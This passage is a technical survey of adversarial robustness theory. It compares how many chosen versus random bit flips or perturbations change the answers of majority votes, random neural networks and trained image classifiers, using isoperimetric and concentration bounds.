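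Of all classifiers that give each answer on half of all inputs, the single-pixel rule has the lowest error rate, but it depends entirely on one pixel. The same expression is approximately a lower limit on the error rate of those in which every bit is pivotal on only a small fraction of inputs, so none of them does noticeably better than majority. This is the "Majority Is Stablest" theorem, which O'Donnell proves in the textbook. Majority is therefore close to the best classifier under random flips among those that don't rely heavily on any one bit, yet about 0.4√n chosen flips still change its answer.

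### The same gap for continuous changes

For real-valued inputs, the corresponding gap is in the ℓ2 length of the change. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, prove that linear classifiers with d input values tolerate random noise about √d times longer than the shortest change that alters the answer. Only the part of a change perpendicular to the boundary between the two answers moves the input toward that boundary. A random change in d dimensions has about 1/√d of its length in any given direction, so it must be about √d times longer to reach the boundary.

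In one example, every pixel has an equal vote. Each image contains one vertical or one horizontal line, and the background is brighter by a small amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. A classifier that adds up the brightness of all pixels is right on every image, but changing each pixel by a is enough to bring an image to the decision boundary. For 28 by 28 pixels and a = 0.01, that is an ℓ2 change of 0.28. Random noise needs an ℓ2 norm about 28 times larger, or 7.8, to have the same effect, which is more than the ℓ2 distance between a vertical and a horizontal line. The classifier is accurate and resists heavy noise, but it does not use the direction of the lines.

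*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the result to nonlinear classifiers and to partly random attacks, in which the attacker is given m random directions and finds the shortest successful change that combines them. This change is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest successful change overall. When m = 1, the attacker controls only how far to go along a single random line, and the factor is √d. When m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10, so being able to combine a small share of the directions recovers most of the attacker's advantage.

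The guarantee is loose for a single random direction because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, the formulas place the required length between 0.3 and 33 times the √d prediction, with a probability of at least 70%. The predictions are much tighter with 250 or more directions.

Nonlinear classifiers have curved boundaries, and the result then holds only if the curvature is small. Let r be the distance from the input to the boundary. A change within the m random directions travels about r√(d/m) before it reaches a flat boundary. Over that length, a boundary that curves like a sphere of radius q bends away from a flat one by about r²d/(2mq). The prediction fails if this is large compared with r. Fawzi and colleagues therefore require

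r/q ≤ (0.2/ζ) × m/d,

where q is the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side at its most sharply curved point, and ζ is a constant close to 1 when m is large. The condition applies separately to the boundary between the current class and each nearby class, so it allows sharp corners where several boundaries meet. It is strictest for purely random noise, where q must be more than 5d times the distance to the boundary.

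To test the prediction, Fawzi and colleagues measured the shortest successful changes for 1,000 images on each of four networks, one for MNIST, one for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet. They varied m from d down to d/100. The average ratio of partly random to unrestricted lengths was never more than 10% above √(d/m), and for three of the networks it stayed within 5%. Individual images varied more, with a standard deviation of about a third of the predicted value on the MNIST network at m = d/100.

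They also restricted an attack to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and positions. This left only about one direction for every 228 input values, but the attack still changed a network's answer with a pattern too faint to see.

The evidence for the curvature condition itself is weaker. Because q is hard to estimate in high dimensions, they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary around randomly chosen images. The boundaries looked nearly flat except where several classes met, and curvature estimates from one set of slices satisfied the condition at m = d/1000. But a slice can miss sharp bends in other directions. The close match between predicted and measured lengths is better evidence that the boundaries are flat enough for the result to hold, although those averages stop at m = d/100 and don't include purely random noise.

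### Why whole flips reduce the attacker's advantage

As with the total-brightness classifier described earlier, an attacker who can change every pixel slightly needs a much smaller ℓ2 perturbation than one who has to flip whole pixels. On the 784-pixel image with a score of 22, the small changes have a combined ℓ2 length of about 22/√784, or 0.79, while twelve flips have a length of 2√12, or about 6.9.

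Random flips move the score about as far for their length as continuous random noise does. Continuous noise of length L typically moves the score by about L. A set of k random flips has length 2√k and typically moves the score by about 2√k, as long as k is small compared with n. Limiting an attack to whole flips, however, makes it much longer.

| Kind of change (784 pixels, score 22) | Chosen | Random | Ratio |
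|---|---|---|---|
| Any size, ℓ2 length | 0.79 | about 22 | 28 |
| Whole flips, ℓ2 length | 6.9 | about 31 | 4.5 |
| Whole flips, number | 12 | about 248 | 21 |

The first row gives the random length at which the typical effect of the noise equals the score. The other two rows use the random-flip count.

For typical inputs, the shortest continuous attack has an ℓ2 length of about 0.8 regardless of the number of pixels n, while random noise needs a length that grows as √n. An attack that uses whole flips needs a length that grows as n^(1/4), so its advantage over random flips in ℓ2 length also grows only as n^(1/4). Its advantage in number of flips still grows as √n, because the number of flips is proportional to the square of the length.

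Restricting an attack to a random part of the image hinders an attacker who makes continuous changes more than one who flips whole pixels. If only 78 randomly selected pixels may change, the continuous attacker must concentrate the whole change in them, which increases its length from 0.79 to 2.5, as the factor √(d/m) predicts. But about 40 of the 78 pixels agree with the answer, so the attacker with whole flips still needs only twelve. That number is available until the selection contains fewer than twelve agreeing pixels, which typically happens only when it has shrunk to about 24 pixels.

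## How many flips does a wide random neural network withstand?

In a vote, each bit adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever the other bits are. A neural network combines its bits in a more complicated way, by passing them through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

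Training usually starts from random weights, so an untrained network is a random classifier. In 2018, De Palma and colleagues calculated how many bit flips such a classifier withstands, in order to study generalization rather than security. Networks with more weights than training examples often do well on new data. One proposed explanation is that random weights mostly produce simple functions, which biases training towards simple rules. A function is simple in this sense if its output stays the same when many input bits flip.

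### Correlated outputs

The inputs are strings of n bits, written as −1 and 1. Every weight and bias is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the variance of the weights is inversely proportional to the number of units in the previous layer. The network outputs a single number, and the sign of that number gives the predicted class.

If the hidden layers are very wide, the output is a sum of many small random terms and therefore follows a normal curve. The outputs for several inputs are jointly normal too, which makes the network a Gaussian process. Its behaviour then depends only on how strongly the outputs for different inputs are correlated across random draws of the weights. For two inputs that differ in h bits, the correlation is F(1 − 2h/n), where the function F depends on the activation function, the number of layers and the variances of the weights and biases. For a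 ReLU network without biases, F consists of applying

Ψ(t) = (√(1 − t²) + (π − arccos t) · t) / π

once for each hidden layer. With two hidden layers and 784 bits, two inputs that are one flip apart have outputs with a correlation of about 0.9975.

The results depend only on the Hamming distance, so they hold for any fixed input. For example, an untrained network is just as robust on an image of a handwritten digit as on random noise.

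By the rotation argument used for majority votes, the chance that the answer differs after h random flips is the arccosine of the correlation, divided by π. For a network with no hidden layers, which is a weighted vote with random weights, F(t) = t.

| Random flips (of 784 bits) | Answer differs, no hidden layers | Answer differs, two hidden ReLU layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| 39 | 14% | 13% |
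| 78 | 20% | 18% |
| 392 | 50% | 34% |
| 784 | 100% | 40% |

The hidden layers make almost no difference when only a few bits flip, but they matter a great deal when many do, because ReLU outputs never become negatively correlated. When every bit flips, a vote without a bias always reverses its answer, while a random network with two hidden layers keeps its answer about 60% of the time.

### The two theorems

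The first theorem concerns the smallest flip count. Let z be the network's output on the original input, divided by the output's standard deviation, and let s be the slope of F at t = 1, which measures how quickly nearby inputs lose their correlation. For large n, the nearest string with a different answer is about

(|z| / 2√s) × √(n / ln n)

flips away. The average of |z| is √(2/π), or about 0.8, so the average distance is √(n/(2πs ln n)). For ReLU, s is at most 1, which makes the average at least

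√(n / (2π ln n)).

Without biases, s equals 1 at any depth. Random biases add the same amount to the output for every input, which reduces s and so increases the distance.

The number of strings at distance h grows roughly as exp(h ln(n/h)), and each has a chance of roughly exp(−z²n/(8sh)) of being classified differently. The proof multiplies the two to get the average number of differently classified strings at that distance. When h is below the value in the theorem, this average tends to zero, so almost no network has such a string. Above that value, the average grows without limit.

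The lower bound is the better-supported half of this result. A large average number of nearby, differently classified strings doesn't show that most networks have one, because a few unusual networks with enormous numbers of them could produce that average. Simulations provide the evidence that typical networks do have such a string at about the predicted distance.

The second theorem states that the random-flip count is at least t₀n, where t₀ is a positive constant that depends only on F. The output, plotted against the fraction of bits flipped in random order, approaches a continuous random curve as n grows. This curve starts away from zero, so some positive fraction of the bits must flip before it reaches zero. The proof doesn't give a value for t₀.

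Since the random flip count can't exceed n, it grows in proportion to n. The smallest flip count grows more slowly than √n, so the ratio between the two increases with input size. The next table uses the first theorem's formula with s = 1 for chosen flips and the value from simulations, 0.33n, for random flips.

| Bits | Smallest flip count | Random-flip count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 33 | 18 |
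| 784 | 4.3 | 259 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 3,300 | 250 |
| 1,000,000 | 107 | 330,000 | 3,100 |

A uniformly random function, which labels each input by a coin toss, withstands far fewer flips than a wide random network. At every input size, one chosen flip or two random flips are enough on average to change its answer. In the random network with 784 input bits and two hidden layers, a single random flip changes the answer only about 2.2% of the time, so about 18 bits per input are pivotal on average, compared with 392 for the random function. The network's pivotal bits belong mostly to the few inputs whose output is close to zero.

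Parity is simple by most standards, since a very short program can compute it, but every flip changes its answer. De Palma and colleagues conclude that a random network computes parity with probability exponentially small in n. Random networks therefore tend to compute functions that resist random flips, which is a narrower property than being simple to describe.

### Why √n for chosen flips and n for random ones

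De Palma and colleagues also give a heuristic argument that explains both growth rates. It measures the output in units of its standard deviation and assumes that the effects of different flips are independent. With s = 1, it runs as follows:

1. Flipping one bit changes the output by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 2/√n. For 784 bits this is 0.071.
2. Random flips add up like the steps of a random walk. After h flips the output has typically moved by 2√(h/n), which reaches 1 when h = n/4, or 196 flips. The output itself is typically about 1 away from zero, so this is roughly when the answer changes.
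3. An attacker can choose the best of n possible flips. The largest of n independent normal values is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations from the mean, or 3.7 for 784 bits, so the best flip moves the output by about 0.26 in the desired direction.
4. Chosen flips all push the same way, so their effects add up in full. After h flips the output has moved by h√(8 ln n / n), which reaches 1 when h = √(n/(8 ln n)), or about 3.8 flips.

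Most of the gap arises because chosen flips all move the output in one direction, while random flips largely cancel. The majority vote has the same gap for the same reason, but all its bits have equal weight, so an attacker gains nothing by looking for the best one. In a random network, some bits matter much more than others, which gives the attacker an extra factor of order √(ln n). On average, changing the output for a 784-bit input therefore takes about 11 chosen flips in a majority vote but only 4.3 in a random network.

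The heuristic puts the constant for chosen flips at 1/√8, or 0.354, while the theorem gives 1/√(2π), or 0.399. The case without hidden layers shows that two simplifications in the heuristic account for the difference. First, the attacker can use the best flip only once. The best √n flips or so have an average effect of only about √(ln n) standard deviations when n is large, so the attack needs √2 times as many flips as the heuristic predicts. Second, the output's average distance from zero is 0.8 rather than 1. Multiplying 0.354 by √2 and by 0.8 gives the theorem's constant.

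### Simulations

De Palma and colleagues simulated networks with two hidden ReLU layers, each with as many units as there were input bits, and no biases. For every input size, they generated 1,000 networks and tested each on one random string. They found a prefactor of 0.405 for chosen flips, within 1.5% of the predicted 0.399. The predicted growth was visible from about 100 bits.

The match is better than one would expect from the theorem alone. The theorem's largest correction term shrinks only as ln(ln n)/ln n, so it is still substantial at a few hundred bits. The theorem also assumes infinitely wide layers, whereas the simulated layers were only as wide as the input.

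For random flips the prefactor was 0.33. The heuristic gives 0.25, which is also the approximate result for a large majority vote. Hidden ReLU layers raise the prefactor because they preserve more of the correlation after many flips, and some runs flip all n bits without changing the answer, which counts as n flips.

In their main simulations, De Palma and colleagues used a greedy search to find the smallest flip count. They could check this method against an exhaustive search only for small inputs of 50, 100 and 150 bits. At 150 bits, the exhaustive search found a differently classified string one flip away for 29.1% of inputs and two flips away for 26.3%. The greedy search gave 31.6% and 22.6%.

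The greedy search can't do better than an exhaustive one. At a distance of one flip, the two searches must agree on any given network, so the difference between 31.6% and 29.1% comes from the separate random samples of networks. With this much noise, the comparison rules out large errors in the greedy search but not small ones. At larger sizes, the greedy results are upper limits on the smallest flip count, and their agreement with the theorem's lower bound is the best evidence that they are close to the true values.

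The theorem also predicts that the distance is proportional to |z|, the network's confidence, and the simulations confirmed this. For 784 bits, the formula gives about 5.4 flips for each standard deviation of output. An input whose output is two standard deviations from zero therefore withstands about 11 chosen flips. About 15% of inputs have outputs so close to zero that a single chosen flip should change the classification.

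### Activation functions and depth

De Palma and colleagues state both theorems for any activation function, but the constants can be much worse than for ReLU. With tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, some choices of weight and bias variance make s grow exponentially with the number of layers. If s reaches 100, the formula's average smallest flip count for 784 bits falls from 4.3 to 0.43, so one flip is usually enough. The heuristic for random flips gives n/(4s), or about two. At that depth the network's labels are much like coin tosses, though both counts would still grow at the stated rates for large enough n.

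The original experiments on simplicity bias used only ReLU networks. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) showed that the bias roughly holds for these networks but isn't universal. In networks with S-shaped activation functions, increasing the weight variance and depth can make the bias arbitrarily weak.

The most extreme S-shape is the sign function, which outputs only −1 or 1. Its correlation function has an infinite slope at t = 1, so the formula for the smallest flip count doesn't apply. Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023), in *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, analysed random networks of this kind, with n units in every layer. If a fraction v of the values in one layer change, each unit in the next layer changes with probability

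(2/π) × arctan √(v/(1 − v)).

When a small fraction v of a layer's inputs flip, the fraction of its units that change is about 0.64√v, much larger than v. Flipping one of 784 input bits therefore changes about 18 units in the first layer, 75 in the second, 157 in the third and 232 in the fourth. In deeper layers the number approaches 392, half the units, at which point the layer's values with and without the flip are unrelated.

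Such a network still resists a small enough amount of random noise if it has a fixed number of layers and its final step is stable under noise. If the depth increases with n, the network becomes noise sensitive, meaning that at any fixed flip probability, the new answer becomes independent of the old one as n grows. Jonasson and colleagues also proved that in sufficiently deep networks whose final step reverses its answer when all its inputs flip, about half of all strings at any given distance from an input have a different answer from that input. This includes the strings one flip away, so both flip counts fall to the coin-toss values.

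Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* that a sufficiently deep random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function. Such a network withstands nearly any set of flips because it gives nearly every input the same answer.

### The same result in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, 2021) extended the analysis to real-valued inputs and to most common architectures, including the convolutional networks used for images. Assuming input values of ordinary size, they proved that with high probability no change with an ℓ1 norm below about √n (ignoring logarithmic factors) alters a random network's classification.

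Limits in the other norms follow because a change's ℓ1 norm is at most √n times its ℓ2 length, with equality when the change spreads evenly over all n values. A change with an ℓ1 norm of √n must therefore have an ℓ2 length of at least 1. By the same reasoning, the largest change to any single value must be at least 1/√n.

| Norm | Norm of the input | Change needed, at least | As a fraction of the input |
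|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | n | about √n | about 1/√n |
| ℓ2 | √n | about 1 | about 1/√n |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | about 1/√n | about 1/√n |

The entries leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The fraction is the same in every norm and can't be much larger in ℓ2. Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that changes of this relative size are enough to change the answer for most inputs when each layer is narrower than the one before. Bartlett and colleagues extended this to random ReLU networks of constant depth with a wide range of layer widths. These networks are almost linear near any given input, so a small step along the gradient changes the answer, as it would in a weighted vote.

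Flip counts match the ℓ1 row. Flipping k bits written as −1 and 1 changes the input by 2k in ℓ1, so an ℓ1 limit that grows as √n gives a flip limit that also grows as √n, up to logarithmic factors. This agrees with the √(n/ln n) of the 2018 theorem. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits greatly underestimate how many flips an input withstands. The 4.3 flips that an average 784-bit input withstands have an ℓ2 length of 4.2, while the ℓ2 limit stays roughly constant as n grows. A single flip exceeds the ℓ∞ limit many times over.

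The 2018 paper suggests extending its theorems to continuous inputs by replacing Hamming distance with squared Euclidean distance. This substitution works for random flips but not for the nearest input that the network classifies differently. It would imply that the shortest ℓ2 change that alters the classification grows roughly as n^(1/4), but the results of Bartlett and colleagues show that its length stays bounded, as it does for a majority vote.

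The 2021 guarantee is more general than the 2018 theorem, but its constants are much weaker. For fully connected networks with 784 input bits, it ensures that at least half of random networks withstand any ℓ1 change of up to 0.14. A single flip has an ℓ1 norm of 2, so the guarantee doesn't cover even one flip until the input has about 1.2 million bits. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that the constants aren't sharp, so the result is useful for showing how the guaranteed distance grows with input size rather than for certifying a particular network.

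A second guarantee covers changes along a single direction fixed in advance, the continuous counterpart of random flips. In at least half of all fully connected random networks, the answer stays the same when the input moves up to 30% of its ℓ2 norm in that direction. This distance grows as √n, while the shortest change that alters the answer stays roughly constant, so their ratio is again of order √n.

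To test the growth rates, De Palma and colleagues attacked four types of random network with several methods per norm and kept the smallest successful change. For each input size, they used 200 random networks and ten random images per network. The median size of the smallest change grew as √n in ℓ1, stayed constant in ℓ2 and shrank as 1/√n in ℓ∞, as predicted.

### From random to trained networks

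Training changes the weights to fit particular data, so these results may not hold for a trained network. For example, they fail if the network learns the single-pixel rule.

De Palma and colleagues trained residual networks, a type of convolutional network, to tell odd from even digits in grey MNIST images or to sort colour CIFAR-10 photographs into two groups of five classes. They attacked 20 images on each of 250 trained networks and compared the median ℓ1 distances with those for random networks of the same design.

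The effect of training on the distance to the boundary depends on the data. On MNIST, training left the distance almost unchanged for real digits and reduced it for random images. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the distance by a factor of roughly three for both real and random images. De Palma and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 networks relied on noise-like patterns, since their accuracy was 98.8% on the training images but only 82.5% on new ones. MNIST digits also have plain backgrounds and similar sizes, which may make it easier to keep them away from a boundary. In the 2018 tests on black-and-white digits, training had moved real digits farther from the boundary than random strings.

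The 2021 guarantee also extends to one idealized kind of training, Bayesian inference, which draws a network at random from those that fit the training labels. The labels must come from a random network of the same kind, because the trained network, averaged over all such labels, then has the same distribution as an untrained one. De Palma and colleagues conjecture that a similar guarantee holds for ordinary training if the labels look typical of a random network.

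Most later theory has instead proved that trained networks are vulnerable. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single gradient step can find adversarial examples for very wide networks whose weights barely move from their random starting values during training. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) shows that badly scaled random starting weights can make such networks less robust, and identifies settings in which a lower test error always comes with less robustness.

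*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that training can also produce a fragile network when a robust one exists. The paper considers two-layer ReLU networks and training inputs of length √d in d dimensions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Some such network classifies all of these inputs correctly and withstands any ℓ2 change up to a fixed fraction of √d. If bits are written as −1 and 1, it withstands a number of flips proportional to d.

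Gradient flow, an idealized version of ordinary training with infinitely small steps, doesn't find that network. If the number of examples is proportional to d and the inputs are close enough to perpendicular, it converges to one in which an ℓ2 change of constant length alters the answer on every training example. That length is about 1/√d of the input's length, the same scale as in a random network. The harmful direction is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of −1 or 1. *Feature Averaging* (2024) traces a similar weakness to gradient descent averaging many separate features, since small changes can disrupt the average more easily than the individual features.

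These vulnerability results put upper limits on robustness, but proving the 2021 conjecture requires a lower limit. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialized transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has at least one input whose output stays the same no matter which single bit is flipped. This is much weaker than a bound on the average flip count, since even a uniformly random function has one such input on average.

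The most direct test of scaling in trained networks comes from Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They trained 192 networks on three collections of colour images, two of photographs and one of AI-generated images. Each collection came in four resolutions, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. The mean squared change per value at which 90% of attacks succeeded generally fell as the resolution rose.

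If trained networks followed the random-network rule exactly, the total ℓ2 length of the change would stay constant. On photographs of vegetable seeds, it rose from about 2.9 to 3.2 for one adversarially trained network and from 1.7 to 4.6 for another. Both lengths shrank relative to the image, but the second shrank much more slowly than the rule predicts. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the general trend comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

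## What does the error rate under random flips imply about the nearest chosen error?

A random-noise test estimates how much of an input's surroundings lies in the classifier's error set, the inputs it gets wrong. An attacker needs only the distance to the nearest error. Formulas give both quantities for votes and wide random networks, but for a trained classifier a tester often has only the error rate. That rate puts an upper limit on the distance for most inputs, because in a high-dimensional space, a set that fills even a small share of the space is close to most points.

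### Gaussian noise and flat boundaries

The argument is simplest for continuous inputs. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to each pixel value, drawn from a normal curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose a flat boundary at distance d from the clean image separates correct answers from errors. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it has standard deviation σ however many pixels the image has. If Φ(t) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of t, the error rate μ is Φ(−d/σ). The distance to the nearest error is therefore

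d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) considers the case of σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, which puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, so a typical noisy image is 24 times as far away as the nearest error. In three dimensions, the noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, so the nearest error would be farther away than a typical noisy point.

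They tested the formula on three CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks, some with ordinary training and others trained on noisy or adversarial images. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network differed most from the prediction, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

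The formula is less reliable for a single image. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

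The same kinds of training also helped against both noise and attacks. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced errors under noise, and training on noise gave some resistance to attacks. Several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken did not reduce errors under noise either.

The exception was MNIST, where an adversarially trained network resisted small ℓ∞ changes, apparently by thresholding its input, but handled noise worse than an ordinary network. Pepper noise, which sets random pixels to one extreme value, is the closest of these tests to random bit flips. Under pepper noise, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network.

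An equal vote over n bits gives the corresponding formula for flips. If each bit flips with probability p, a score of S has an average of S(1 − 2p) after the noise and a standard deviation of 2√(np(1 − p)). The smallest flip count is about S/2, so an error rate of μ implies

smallest flip count ≈ −Φ⁻¹(μ) × √(np(1 − p)) / (1 − 2p).

With 784 pixels and p = 0.05, the noise flips about 39 pixels. If these random flips change the answer 1% of the time, about 16 chosen flips are enough to change it.

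### The error set that keeps its distance best

A trained classifier's errors can form any shape, so a general limit on the distance to the nearest error has to hold for the shape that stays farthest from other inputs. For Gaussian noise, that shape is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share μ of noisy copies are errors, and μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with equality for a half-space.

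Ford and colleagues attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and found that all five networks were already close to the limit. Such networks can become much more robust on noisy images only by making fewer errors on them, and the required error rates soon become tiny. At σ = 0.6, the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 units from a typical noisy image.

For binary inputs, the best shape is a Hamming ball, which contains every input within a certain number of flips of some centre. Harper proved in 1966 that among all sets of a given size, Hamming balls gain the fewest new members when every input one flip away joins the set. Diochnos and colleagues use a sharpened form of this theorem to limit the robustness of any classifier on uniformly random inputs. Their proof runs roughly as follows:

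1. Let the error set contain a share μ of all 2ⁿ inputs. Compare it with a Hamming ball of the same size around the all-zero input, which consists of the inputs with at most k ones.
2. Add every input that is one flip away from each set. By Harper's theorem, the enlarged error set is at least as big as the enlarged ball, which now contains the inputs with at most k + 1 ones.
3. Repeat this r times. The share of inputs within r flips of an error is then at least the share of inputs with at most k + r ones.
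4. The number of ones in a random input roughly follows a normal curve with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, which gives the size of that share.

For n = 784, the number of ones in a uniformly random input has mean 392 and standard deviation 14. About 1% of inputs have 359 ones or fewer, and about half have 392 or fewer. So if a classifier is wrong on 1% of all inputs, at least half of all inputs lie within 33 flips of an error.

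About 1.17√n chosen flips per input raise the error rate from 1% to at least 50%, and about 2.34√n raise it to 99%. For 784 bits, about 65 flips are enough to reach 99%. The proof depends only on the size of the error set, so the result holds for every classifier and every set of true labels.

The worst case for the attacker is a classifier that is wrong exactly when an image has few white pixels. Most error sets of the same size are much easier to reach. If the errors were a random 1% of all inputs, about eight of the 784 images one flip away from a typical input would be errors, so a single chosen flip would almost always be enough.

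### A bound that also covers noise around one input

Harper's theorem applies to uniformly random inputs. A slightly weaker bound holds whenever the bits are independent, even if some are more likely to be 1 than others, so this bound covers noise that flips each bit of a particular image independently.

Let D(x) be the number of flips between an input x and the nearest error. Changing one bit of x changes D(x) by at most 1, so by McDiarmid's bounded-differences inequality, the probability that D(x) falls below its average by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/n).

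An input is an error exactly when D(x) = 0, which means that D falls short of its average by the whole average. Setting t equal to the average of D gives

μ ≤ exp(−2 × (average of D)² / n),

and solving for the average gives

average of D ≤ √(n ln(1/μ) / 2).

For 784 bits and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 42.5 flips. For an error rate of one in a trillion, it rises only to 104, because the limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of 1/μ.

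| Error rate (784 bits) | Flips that reach an error from half of uniform inputs | Limit on the average distance, any independent bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 30 |
| 1% | 33 | 43 |
| 0.1% | 43 | 52 |
| One in a million | 66 | 74 |
| One in a trillion | 98 | 104 |

The middle column uses Harper's theorem and a normal approximation. Diochnos and colleagues also prove a version without the approximation, which gives the same expression as the bounded-differences limit when the error rate after the attack is 50%.

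For light noise the bounded-differences limit is loose, because it doesn't use the flip probability. At p = 0.05 each bit has a variance of p(1 − p), or 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for a fair coin toss. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance, and for 784 bits and a 1% error rate it lowers the limit from 43 flips to about 20, not far above the 16 that the equal vote needs.

### From noisy copies to the clean input

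These limits give the distance from a typical noisy copy to an error. An attacker usually starts from the clean image, which may be much farther from one.

Suppose a classifier is right on every image that differs from a certain clean image in fewer than 54 pixels, and wrong on all others. At p = 0.05, the error rate is just over 1%, because that is the fraction of noisy copies with 54 or more flips. The nearest error is 54 flips from the clean image, well above the 43 in the table, but only 15 flips from a typical noisy copy, which already has 39.

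For a 784-pixel image, fewer than 1% of noisy copies have more than 54 flips, so an error rate of 1% means that at least one error lies within 54 flips of the clean image. The error rate alone doesn't guarantee a closer error. It therefore can't show that choosing the flips gives an attacker any advantage on this image, since 54 is more than the noise typically flips.

Gaussian noise allows a more extreme case. If σ = 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions and the errors are all the points outside a sphere of radius 5.71 around the clean image, the error rate is about 1% and a typical noisy copy is only about 0.17 from an error. The clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, whereas with a flat boundary and the same error rate it would be 0.23 away.

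The distance can also be far below every limit in the table. For example, the single-pixel rule changes its answer on only 1% of noisy copies at p = 0.01, but one chosen flip is enough to change it. To learn more from the error rate, a tester has to know something about the shape of the boundary. Measurements by Ford and colleagues suggest that for ordinary photograph classifiers the boundary is often flat enough for the linear formula to be a fair guide.

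### No errors in N trials

If noise causes an error with probability μ, the chance of seeing none in N independent trials is (1 − μ)ᴺ, or about exp(−μN). This falls to 5% when μN is about 3. A tester who sees no errors can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that μ is below 3/N, which is three in a million after a million trials.

A low error rate can't guarantee that the nearest error is far away, because the isoperimetric limits are all upper limits on that distance. The errors may be too rare to show up in random trials, as with the harmful set of five pixels described earlier. At p = 0.01, noise flips all five pixels about once in ten billion trials.

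Observing no errors under random flips also doesn't put an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. An error rate of exactly three in a million would limit the average distance from noisy copies to the nearest error to about 71 flips, but the true rate could be far lower, and the limit rises as the rate falls. If the classifier makes no errors at all, an attacker has none to find. Certificates based on random flips avoid these problems by certifying a different classifier, which takes a vote over many noisy copies.

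### Do the limits bind classifiers of real data?

A classifier can be wrong on half of all uniformly random images, which look like static, and still label every real digit correctly. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't cover the distributions that produce images or voices.

The theorems rely on concentration of measure, which means that every set with a noticeable share of the probability lies close to almost all inputs. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured how strongly real images show this property. They searched for a set that contains at least a given share of a dataset's images but grows as little as possible when expanded to include every image within the attacker's budget of it. If concentration explained the weakness of trained networks, even this set would grow about as much as the networks' error rates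 do under attack.

| Images and budget | Defended network, error before and under attack | Best error set found, before and after growth |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ = 0.3 | 1.2%, 10.7% | 1.4%, 8.3% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 = 1.5 | 1.0%, 20.0% | 1.1%, 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ = 8/255 | 12.7%, 53.0% | 14.2%, 29.2% |

Only the first network was close to the best possible result. The best error sets found grow to only about a tenth of the second network's error rate under attack and just over half of the third's, so concentration can't explain the rest of those error rates. A better search could not have narrowed these gaps, and might have widened them by finding sets that grow even less.

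The comparison shows that a robust error set exists, but perhaps no learning algorithm can produce a classifier with those errors. Later progress suggests that better training could close much of the CIFAR-10 gap. The network mentioned earlier that keeps 67.7% accuracy at 8/255 misclassifies 32.3% of attacked images, far fewer than the 53.0% in the table.

Other estimates support the same conclusion. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) replaces the dataset with a model that generates similar images, and finds a large gap between the theoretical limit and the best defended networks on both MNIST and ImageNet. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) uses half-spaces as candidate error sets, which makes the estimates more accurate and strengthens the conclusion. *Understanding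 Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that a realistic limit must account for the images' labels.

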